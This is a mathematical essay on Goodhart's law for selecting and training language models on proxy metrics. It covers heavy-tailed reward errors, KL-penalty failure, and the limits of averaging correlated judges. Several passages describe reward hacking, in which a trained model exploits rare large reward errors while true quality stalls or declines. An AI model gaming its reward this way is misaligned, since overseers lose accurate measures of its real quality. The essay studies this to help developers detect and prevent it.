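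When proxies disagree for no clear reason, it is better to use the disagreement to decide where to sample than to act on the highest forecast. Acting on the highest forecast is cautious, but the highest of several noisy forecasts tends to be too high, just as the best score among 1,000 versions does. Fitting the Gumbel-tail line requires only the ten riskiest queries, and Jones and colleagues suggest saving compute by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among them. A developer could shortlist every query that any of the low-compute proxies ranks near the top, and run the repeated sampling on those. It should add some queries at random, in case these proxies all rank the same dangerous queries too low.

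## What selecting on one metric does to the goal

Suppose the developer scores each of its 1,000 versions of the chat model on a single metric, M = G + error, and keeps only those above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average M of the versions it keeps rises too. Their average G may rise, level off or fall, depending on the tails of the distributions of G and the error, and on whether the two are related.

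### Normal error

Assume first that the goal and the error both follow a bell curve with mean zero (more exactly, that they are jointly normal). Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if the metric tends to underrate good versions. Split the goal into a part that follows the score and a remainder R:

$$G = kM + R$$

Choose k so that R is uncorrelated with M. This requires Cov(G, M) = k·Var(M). Since Cov(G, M) = a + c and Var(M) = a + b + 2c,

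$$k = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so R averages zero at every score. Therefore

$$E[G \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the slope is one half, so on average half of any gain in score is a gain in the goal, as in the earlier winner's-curse example. The highest-scoring of 1,000 versions averages about 2.3 on the goal, compared with 3.2 if the developer could select on the goal itself. Testing more versions still helps, and the highest-scoring of a million would average about 3.4.

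The correlation between metric and goal falls as selection gets stricter. It is 0.71 across all versions, about 0.25 among the top 0.1% of scorers and just under 0.2 among the top one in a million. The top scorers have nearly the same M, but R varies as much among them as among other versions, so the small differences in M explain little of the variation in G. The developer can hardly use M to tell which of its top versions is best, but those versions are still better on average than a less select group. A correlation that falls to zero among top scorers is therefore not evidence that selecting on the metric does harm.

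### Heavy-tailed error

Keep the goal standard normal, but let the error be independent of it with P(error > x) = 1/x² for x above 1. (This error is always positive and averages 2, but only its tail matters here.) There are three main ways for a version to score at least 10:

- The goal alone is at least 10. The chance is about 8 in 10²⁴.
- The goal and the error are both at least 5. The chance is about one in 90 million.
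- The error alone is at least 10. The chance is one in 100.

Almost every version that scores this high has a large error and does only ordinarily well on the goal, because the error's power-law tail shrinks much more slowly than the goal's bell-curve tail.

If both terms are normal instead, the probability density of a pair (g, e) is proportional to $e^{-(g^2+e^2)/2}$. For a fixed sum, the density is highest when g and e are equal, so a score of 10 most likely has about 5 from each.

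| Score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the power-law error, the expected goal at a high score m is about 3/m. The error's density is 2/x³, so the density of the goal g, given a score of m, is proportional to $e^{-g^2/2}(m-g)^{-3}$. When m is large, this density is close to a bell curve centred on 3/m.

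Choosing from more versions now makes the result worse. The top scorer among ten versions has an average goal value of about 0.7. Among 1,000 versions, that average falls below 0.1, because the top score is typically around 30 and nearly all of it is error.

When the goal and the error are both heavy-tailed, the one with the heavier tail accounts for nearly all of the extreme scores, according to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical essay on the same model. This is good for the developer if the goal has the heavier tail. If the tails are equal, a very high score comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error, with even odds.

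### The general theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the goal returns to its unselected average under three conditions:

1. The goal and the error are independent, and the goal has a finite average.
2. The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors must be about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level.
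3. The goal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. For some p > 1, the ratio $t^p\,P(G > t)/P(\text{error} > t)$ must go to zero as t grows.

Then E[G | M ≥ t] approaches E[G] as t rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, because selecting this hard leaves the developer no better off, on average, than picking a version at random.

They also prove that stricter selection can keep improving the goal. Suppose the error is independent of the goal and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, meaning that P(error > t + 1)/P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. If the goal has a finite average and no upper limit, its average among the selected versions grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

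When the error is independent of the goal, selecting on M also gives an average goal value at least as high as choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail. A version with a higher goal value needs less error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a version with a lower one.

### Why a small KL divergence may not help

Developers who train on a reward model often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. They maximise E[M] − β·KL, where a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. They hope the reward model's errors are small near the data it learned from.

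Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting the KL divergence from the original model can fail when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average. For any target score and any limit, however small, some model within the limit beats the target. This result holds even if the error and the goal are not independent.

The proof constructs such a model by choosing a high score t, raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and leaving all other proportions unchanged. As t grows, the KL divergence goes to zero, while the average score still rises by at least about c.

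For example, suppose that P(M > x) = 1/x² under the original model, and take t = 100,000 and c = 10. The original model scores above t once in ten billion answers, and the altered model does so once in 10,000. Answers above t score 200,000 on average, so the average score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is only about 0.0013.

The other 9,999 answers in 10,000 are distributed as before. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can't raise its average by much. But the average may hide rare harm, because one answer in 10,000 now comes from the extreme tail of errors, and the theorem doesn't limit how bad that answer can be.

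When the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the KL penalty works as hoped. If the goal also has no upper limit and scores vary continuously, the optimal model's average goal value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The unfavourable theorem shows that bad models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may let the goal grow too. They are more worried about adjusting β to keep the KL divergence near a target. In their informal model, the system can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large that error is. Once the reward is very high, the most effective way to raise it further at the same KL divergence is to exploit larger errors and let ordinary quality decline.

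A different penalty can close this particular gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. At order 2 it is

$$D_2(P \,\|\, Q) = \ln \sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)}$$

In the example above, $D_2$ is about 4.6. Raising t to ten million cuts the KL divergence to about 0.00002 but leaves $D_2$ at about 4.6, so a penalty based on $D_2$ does not vanish as the exploited answers become more extreme.

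Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence bounds the average reward if the tail of the reward distribution shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$ for some positive K and θ. Many heavy-tailed rewards meet this condition, but power laws do not. In their experiments, which include rewards with artificially heavy tails, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to a separate "gold" reward than the KL penalty did.

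Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Raising an answer's probability from one in ten billion to one in 10,000 would take at least a million draws for each answer shown.

### Whether reward models have heavy-tailed error

Measuring the error's tail directly requires measuring the goal too, so Kwa and colleagues measured the reward M instead. They reasoned that if M is light-tailed, the error is probably light-tailed too. They studied two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha.

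Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic source. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the small model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards from Starling. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama would almost never write it, since the natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.4, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. Keeping Llama's highest-scoring answers would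 give a far larger gain at the same KL divergence. The search found nothing like the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the unfavourable theorem requires.

This evidence suggests that the tails are light but doesn't prove it. A sample of 16,000 contains hardly any events rarer than one in 10,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The reward could also be light-tailed because the goal and the error are both heavy-tailed and cancel each other out, although Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The evidence also comes from only two reward models, both from 2024 or earlier, so it supports only weak conclusions about today's models.

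Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, used a classifier to score the toxicity of four language models' answers from 0 to 1, on 30,000 prompts per model. The raw scores looked strongly heavy-tailed, but only because the most toxic answers pile up at the upper limit of 1. When Zhou replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, the tails looked light.

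Another apparent effect came from using too small a sample. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, with the estimated index rising from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two indices were 0.91 and 0.92. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,400 prompts per condition when the estimate uses only the top 5% of scores. These mistakes exaggerated heavy tails and differences between tails, so they give no particular reason to doubt the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found, but they do show that a sample of this size reveals little about extremes.

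The cut-off for the tail is also hard to choose. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail of the reward distribution separately for each prompt, from a limited number of candidate answers. Using only the few highest rewards makes the estimate vary a lot from sample to sample, but using many lets ordinary answers bias it.

Zhou's transformation changes the apparent tail of the scores but not their order, so best-of-n would pick the same answer before and after. For best-of-n, a heavy tail in the scores is therefore partly a result of the scale the developer chose. When a model is trained on the average reward, however, changing the scale changes what the model optimises.

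A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart, in the sense of Kwa and colleagues, by bounding the reward, since the average reward then can't grow without limit. But bounding the reward can introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are clipped to a fixed range, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Benign, weak, strong and catastrophic forms

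Two papers define degrees of Goodhart's law in this model, and they use the same words for different things.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look mainly at the correlation between the metric M and the goal G among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation is close to zero and strong if it is negative. They also define an infinite form, in which the average value of G falls without limit.

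Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give more weight to the goal itself:

- In the benign form, the correlation goes to zero but the average goal still approaches its maximum (or grows without limit if it has none).
- In the weak form, the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong form, the average goal falls to its minimum.

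The same case can therefore have two labels:

| Goal and independent error | Average goal under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, normal error | Grows without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal from 0 to 1, exponential error | Levels off above 0.5 | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform goal from 0 to 1, power-law error | Returns to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |

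The last case is also catastrophic in the sense of Kwa and colleagues, because the goal returns to its unselected average of 0.5.

The exponential case also shows why a zero correlation need not mean harm. Suppose the error averages 0.1. For any threshold above 1, the chance that a version passes is proportional to $e^{10g}$, where g is its goal value, so the passing versions have the same average goal value, 0.90, at every such threshold. Within this group, M carries no information about G. Raising the threshold further therefore brings no more benefit, but it doesn't undo the gain from earlier selection.

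*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run that resembles this plateau, though at a much lower level. A legal reasoning model was trained on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero and the correlation between the two hovered around zero. This correlation is between rewards over the course of training, not among top scorers, but it is also compatible with a goal that neither rises nor falls.

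With power-law error the correlation can turn negative. A version with a low goal passes a high threshold only if its error is larger, and power-law errors that exceed a larger gap tend to exceed it by more. If the error's density falls as $x^{-\beta}$, a passing version with goal g has an expected score of

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

This decreases as g rises, so the very highest scores tend to belong to versions with lower goal values. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculation, the average goal value first rises with the threshold, then falls sharply towards 0.5.

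How hard a developer can safely select depends much more on the tail of the error than on the overall correlation. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all versions. If the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, keeping fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb. If the error is normal, the same formulas allow selection down to roughly one in 50 billion before the correlation among top scorers becomes small, and even then the average goal keeps rising. A high correlation on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that best-of-1,000 selection is safe.

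A successful trial at moderate selection doesn't rule out the strong form of Goodhart's law under more extreme selection. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both the goal and the error power-law tails, with the goal's tail lighter, the strong form appeared only at around the top one in four million.

### When the error depends on the goal

Most of the favourable results assume that a metric's error is independent of true quality, which is unlikely to hold for language models. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of AI-written research plans. More complicated plans may have larger effects, good or bad, and also be harder to evaluate, so both their true value and the error in scoring them would vary more. Kwa and colleagues also see indirect evidence of dependence in reward models. Earlier experiments found overoptimisation, in which true quality falls as a reward model's score keeps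 rising. Independent, light-tailed error shouldn't cause this, so they suspect that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike.

Dependence can reverse the goal even when everything is normal. The slope (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) is negative whenever c is below −a:

| Variance of goal (a) | Variance of error (b) | Covariance (c) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
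| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

In the last row, each extra unit of goal comes with 1.5 units less error on average, so better versions score lower. A judge model might produce this pattern if it took off more marks for admitting uncertainty than it gave for being right. Among versions that score 4, the average goal is −1, which is worse than a random choice, and it falls further as the score rises, even without a heavy tail.

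The second row shows that negative covariance can also help. There the goal varies more than the error, and the metric understates differences between versions, so a one-point gain in score goes with a gain of 1.25 in the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for normal distributions only for a > b. Under that condition a reversal is impossible, because the size of c can't exceed √(ab), which is less than a.

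Making a metric more accurate for good versions can also make selection less effective. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal has a standard normal distribution. The metric's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the metric is right on average at every level of the goal and exactly right for the best versions. If the error had variance 4 everywhere and were independent of the goal, the average goal would rise by 0.2 for each extra point of score. In their example it levels off, because very high scores almost always come from middling versions with large errors. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the selected versions concentrate at the top of the middle range.

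El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail for worse versions. Extreme scores then come mostly from extremely bad versions, so as selection gets stricter, the selected versions' average value on the goal falls without limit. A developer who checked only the error's average and variance would not detect the problem.

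Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. Taken over all versions, the error has a power-law density proportional to $x^{-b}$ above a minimum value η (here b is the exponent, not the variance). At a high threshold m,

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

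With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the average goal is about one in 10,000 if b = 3 and about one in 100 million if b = 5, where the tail is lighter.

However, this comparison holds the threshold fixed while the selection pressure varies. The share of versions that pass the threshold is also about $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, so far fewer pass when b = 5. If the developer keeps the top one in 10,000 in both cases, the average goal is about 1/10,000 in each. The goal falls to its minimum because small goals are linked to large errors. The exponent mainly affects what score a given amount of selection produces.

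A feedback loop can create such a link. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever it has shown them, and the metric badly underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest metric score reached only 986 on the goal, while the best setting reached 56,539.

Maier and colleagues conclude from the two formal papers that a strong regime, in which further optimisation harms the goal, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in the many respects that a metric leaves out. They accept that nobody can know the error's tail in advance. The mathematics only partly supports their conclusion. Heavy-tailed error can make further selection useless and undo earlier gains, but if the error is independent of the goal, it can't make the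 result worse than a random choice. For that to happen, the metric must overrate bad systems in particular, and the developer can't tell from the tail of its scores whether it does. The developer could learn more by having people carefully review a few of the top-scoring versions alongside a few ordinary ones, though a small review would still miss failures as rare as one answer in a million.

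## What combining several metrics removes and what it leaves

A developer with several metrics has to turn them into one decision. It can average the scores, take each version's lowest score, or set a pass mark on every metric and reject any version that misses one. All three rules can reduce errors that affect one metric at a time, but none removes an error that affects every metric on the same version.

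### Three rules for combining scores

The rules can pick different winners from the same scores. Here are the four invented versions from the Pareto example again, with helpfulness multiplied by ten so that every score is out of 100:

| Version | Helpfulness | Refusal tests | Factuality | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 98 | 84 | 85.3 | 74 |
| B | 71 | 98 | 81 | 83.3 | 71 |
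| C | 79 | 95 | 80 | 84.7 | 79 |
| D | 68 | 99 | 88 | 85.0 | 68 |

System A has the highest average score, while the highest minimum score belongs to C, which has the worst result on the refusal tests. Only A and B meet the pass marks of 70, 97 and 80, and the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

The minimum picks C because helpfulness has the lowest number for every version, so the other two metrics have no influence. Before taking a minimum, the developer has to put the metrics on a scale where equal numbers mean equally good results. An average needs a common scale too, though mismatched scales usually do less damage there.

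A set of pass marks works much like a minimum, because a version passes if its smallest margin over any mark is at least zero. Unlike a minimum, it gives no credit for points above the mark, so a version gains no extra advantage from a metric that greatly overrates it.

To compare the rules, suppose that all the metrics are on a common scale and measure the same goal, G, so metric j gives G + error j. The average score is G plus the average error, and the minimum score is G plus the lowest error. This assumption fits three judges of factuality better than the running example, where helpfulness and refusals are different parts of what the developer wants.

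### How much error an average removes

Let each of J metrics have error variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two metrics. The variance of the summed errors has J variance terms of σ² and J(J − 1) covariance terms that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho(J-1)}{J}\right)$$

As J grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches ρσ². The effective number of metrics is how many independent metrics would give the same variance:

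$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation ρ | 4 metrics | 10 metrics | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

When metrics have a correlation of 0.5, ten are barely better than four, and no number of them is better than two independent metrics.

Correlations between language-model judges can be close to that level. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. Each model classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

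The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

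The obvious remedies helped little or not at all. Judges from different model families were almost as correlated (0.39) as judges from the same family (about 0.44), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Across four datasets, the more stable methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

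Some of these shared errors may reflect disputes about the label, since people often disagree about such sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was still 2.67. The result also held when nine judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, where the effective number was 1.99. In all of these tasks the judges choose between fixed options, so the correlation might be different for judges that write long assessments.

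### What a search can exploit

Lower error variance helps most when the developer selects hard. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound how much the average of several metrics overstates the quality of the best-scoring of K candidates. Leaving aside any constant offset that affects all candidates equally, the bound is

$$E[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

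The sub-Gaussian condition requires the error to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. More precisely, the average of $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{error}}$ must be at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every λ.

The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. For any positive λ, $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{largest error}}$ is at most the sum of $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{error}}$ over all candidates, and the expected value of that sum is at most $K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most $(\ln K)/\lambda + \lambda v/2$, which is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K/v}$.

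The third column below gives the bound for σ = 1 and K = 32. The last two columns show what would happen on average if the goal and the errors were all normally distributed and the goal had variance 1.

| Metrics | Error variance v | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Goal value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.63 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
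| Unlimited number, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Four, ρ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

If the developer selected on the goal itself, the winner's goal value would be about 2.1. Moving from one metric to four correlated ones cuts the overstatement by about a third but raises the winner's goal value by only about a tenth.

Searching over more candidates can cancel the benefit of combining metrics. The bound depends on v times ln K, so four metrics with a correlation of 0.5 have the same bound at 256 candidates as one metric has at 32, which is 2.63. Even with an unlimited number of such metrics, the bound would reach 2.63 at 1,024 candidates, roughly the size of the search in the running example. With four independent metrics, it would reach 2.63 only at about a million candidates.

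The bound is loose: when Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search size with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it. The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred and equally well behaved after each adaptation. Training may violate that condition, because it can move a system towards answers on which the metrics are wrong.

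### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

The developer needs to know the errors to compute their correlation, and it cannot work them out from the scores alone. If three metrics each give a version a score of 8, its goal value may be 8, with no error, or 5, with an error of 3 in every metric.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general version. For any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero, adding h to the goal and subtracting it from every metric's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Every statistic computed from the scores also stays the same, including the disagreement between metrics. Therefore, no amount of scoring with the same metrics can distinguish real quality from an error that they all share. The developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors behave.

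Disagreement can even point the wrong way. Measure it by the average squared distance of each metric from the panel's mean. If the metrics have no separate constant offsets, its expected value is

$$E[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The metrics' disagreement and the variance of their average error add up to σ², the error variance of each metric. If σ² is fixed, a panel that agrees more therefore has a less accurate average. With four metrics and σ = 1, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 cuts the disagreement from 0.75 to 0.075 and raises the variance of the average error from 0.25 to 0.925. A small σ also produces high agreement, which is what the developer hopes for, but the developer can't tell from the scores whether σ is small or the errors are correlated.

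The nine judges on Kohli's panel were unanimous on 319 pairs of sentences and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

A held-out metric can provide the outside evidence, but it has errors of its own. If the developer measures each metric's error by subtracting the held-out score from that metric's score, the held-out metric's error enters every difference and looks like an error the metrics share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two held-out metrics can correct for this, provided that their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's errors. The developer multiplies the differences from the first by the differences from the second, and the held-out metrics' errors cancel on average.

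Finding two suitable metrics is harder. Afrin and Shihab compared how two held-out models from different families ranked answers. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

### A test with five reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and five reward models scored the answers. The researchers kept 120 problems for the final test. They compared the plain average with the minimum, the best single reward model and three more elaborate rules.

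The small model was right only about 3% of the time, and 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The plain average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum for 13 and the best single reward model for 9. The other rules picked correct answers for 11 to 13. None of the differences from the plain average was statistically clear.

Panels outperformed a typical single model. Using all five models raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) over the average for the five individually. The reduction in score inflation was clearer, at 0.107 on the calibrated scale (0.080 to 0.139). Taking the minimum inflated scores more than the plain average did, and only a rule that weighted the models by the covariance of their errors inflated them as little as the average.

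As in the normal example, the effect on the reported score was large and the effect on the choice was small. But the test used only one task and one very weak answer-writer, and with so few correct answers it could easily have missed a useful difference between rules.

In an earlier test, the same researchers compared panels of up to four reward models and found that the effective number of independent models was only about 1.5. They measured errors against a held-out reward model, whose noise would make the errors look more correlated than they were. They also found that the panels reduced overstatement more than they reduced the loss of quality.

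Afrin and Shihab tried to use their theory to certify an upper limit on the overstatement without assuming normally distributed errors. The limit was valid but useless with only 80 problems. The estimated error variance was about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the certified limit was never tighter than the one already set by the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

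### Averages and minimums with heavy tails

Averaging is much less effective against rare, enormous errors. Suppose four metrics have independent errors with the power-law tail from the previous section, P(error > x) = 1/x². Each then has a 1% chance of an error above 10.

For the average error to exceed 10, the four errors must add up to more than 40. By far the most likely way for this to happen is for one of them to be very large. A single error exceeds 40 with probability 1/1,600, so the chance that one of the four does is about 4/1,600, or 0.25%. The other three errors contribute about 6 to the total, which raises the chance of exceeding 40 to about 0.35%. Using four metrics instead of one therefore reduces the risk only from 1% to about 0.35%.

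If the errors were normally distributed, the same average would reduce the chance of a large error far more. A single metric has a chance of about one in 30,000 of an error more than four standard deviations above zero. For the average error of four independent metrics, that same size is eight standard deviations above zero, which has a chance below one in a thousand trillion.

The minimum exceeds 10 only if all four errors do. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, and the chance that the minimum exceeds x is 1/x⁸. That is still a heavy tail, so by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, sufficiently extreme selection could bring the goal back to its unselected average. But among 1,000 versions, the largest minimum error would typically be between 2 and 3, compared with about 30 for a single metric.

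The result is very different if the metrics share a fault. Suppose one version in 1,000 has a feature, such as a confident style that every judge mistakes for knowledge, that makes all four metrics overrate it by more than 10.

| Chance of a combined error above 10 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | about 0.0025 | 0.00000001 |
| With a shared fault in one version in 1,000 | about 0.0035 | about 0.001 |

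The fault makes the average only slightly worse but raises the risk 100,000-fold when the minimum is used. If a developer is choosing among 1,000 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault. If the other versions have goal values within a few points of each other, the developer will probably choose the faulty one. Adding more metrics with the same fault would not lower the 0.001 chance that a version has it.

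### What the minimum costs

Taking the minimum of several metrics protects against a single metric that scores a version too high, but it makes the result sensitive to a single metric that scores a version too low. If a judge can't parse the format of a good version's answers and gives it zero, an average of four metrics loses a quarter of that version's score, while the minimum falls to zero and the broken metric alone decides the outcome.

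Chen (2026) reports such a mistake in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which compares 67 language models on the same questions. The program first used to extract answers mis-scored some models that wrote long replies. The measured accuracy of one of them, Llama-4-Maverick, was off by 26 percentage points.

The minimum is also noisier than the average when errors are roughly normal. For four independent normal errors with variance 1, the average has variance 0.25 and the minimum about 0.49. The minimum is about one point too low on average, and it falls further as the developer adds metrics. This bias doesn't matter when comparing versions on the same metrics, but it makes a fixed threshold stricter with each added metric.

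Pass marks have a similar drawback. If each of four independent metrics wrongly rejects 10% of good versions, only 66% of good versions pass all four. With 20 such metrics, only 12% pass. The developer can lower the marks, but this also lets more bad versions through.

The best rule therefore depends on the errors the developer expects. An average works well when the metrics' errors are frequent, moderate and mostly separate. A minimum or a set of pass marks works better when one metric may greatly overrate a bad version, as long as someone checks whether broken metrics caused any of the rejections.

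### Why correlation doesn't determine joint failure

The effective number of metrics describes the variance of their average error. It is calculated from correlations between pairs of metrics, which don't determine how often all the metrics fail together.

Suppose that three metrics each examine 1,000 harmful answers. Each metric misses 100 of them, and every pair of metrics has 20 misses in common. The correlation between any two is 0.11. These facts fit both of the following cases:

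| Harmful answers missed by | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| No metric | 760 | 740 |
| Exactly one metric | 180 | 240 |
| Exactly two metrics | 60 | 0 |
| All three metrics | 0 | 20 |

If the developer blocks an answer whenever at least one metric flags it, they block every harmful answer in the first case but let 20 through in the second. The individual miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to tell the cases apart. Chen states the general result for three or more models and describes it as a classical mathematical fact.

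Even with only two metrics, the correlation doesn't settle what happens in the extremes if scores are continuous. Tail dependence measures this directly. Choose a level for each metric that its error exceeds with probability u, and ask how often the second error is above its level when the first is above its own:

$$\lambda = \lim_{u \to 0} P(\text{error}_2 \text{ in its top } u \mid \text{error}_1 \text{ in its top } u)$$

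If two errors are jointly normal, λ is zero for any correlation below 1, so the more extreme one error is, the less likely the other is to be as extreme. With a correlation of 0.5, when one error is in its top 1%, the other is also in its top 1% about 13% of the time. That share falls to about 5% for the top 0.1% and about 0.5% for the top one in a million.

The Student-t distribution behaves differently. Multiplying two normal errors by the same random factor, usually moderate but occasionally huge, can produce a pair of Student-t errors. For metrics, this factor might represent how unusual an answer is. An answer in a rare language could make every metric erratic at once, even if the metrics do not usually err in the same direction.

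With three degrees of freedom, which gives fairly heavy tails, and a correlation of 0.5, λ is about 0.31. If each error has a 1% chance of exceeding 10, both will exceed it roughly three times in 1,000, compared with once in 10,000 if the errors were independent. Even with a correlation of zero, λ is about 0.12. *Selected Methods for non-Gaussian Data Analysis* (2018) gives a similar example, in which three standard measures of correlation are all zero but joint extremes occur.

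Ordinary test data may not reveal whether the metrics tend to make extreme errors together. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes that, at moderate correlations, a Student-t pattern of dependence with many degrees of freedom may be hard to distinguish statistically from a normal one. A developer with a few hundred graded answers has very few extreme errors to examine, and even fewer that occur in several metrics at once.

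### How often 67 models fail together

Chen found that all 67 models tested gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The models came from 21 providers and included the strongest then available. Any system that picks one of these models' answers, by voting or otherwise, must therefore be wrong on at least those 17 problems.

Chen then calculated how often all 67 models should fail together if their errors had Gaussian dependence with the measured correlations. The predicted rate was 2.1% using a single average correlation and 2.3% using a separate correlation for each pair. Assuming tail dependence raised it to 2.6%. The Gaussian prediction was accurate for randomly chosen pairs of models but became too low as the pool grew. For the full pool, the actual rate was about 2.5 times the prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

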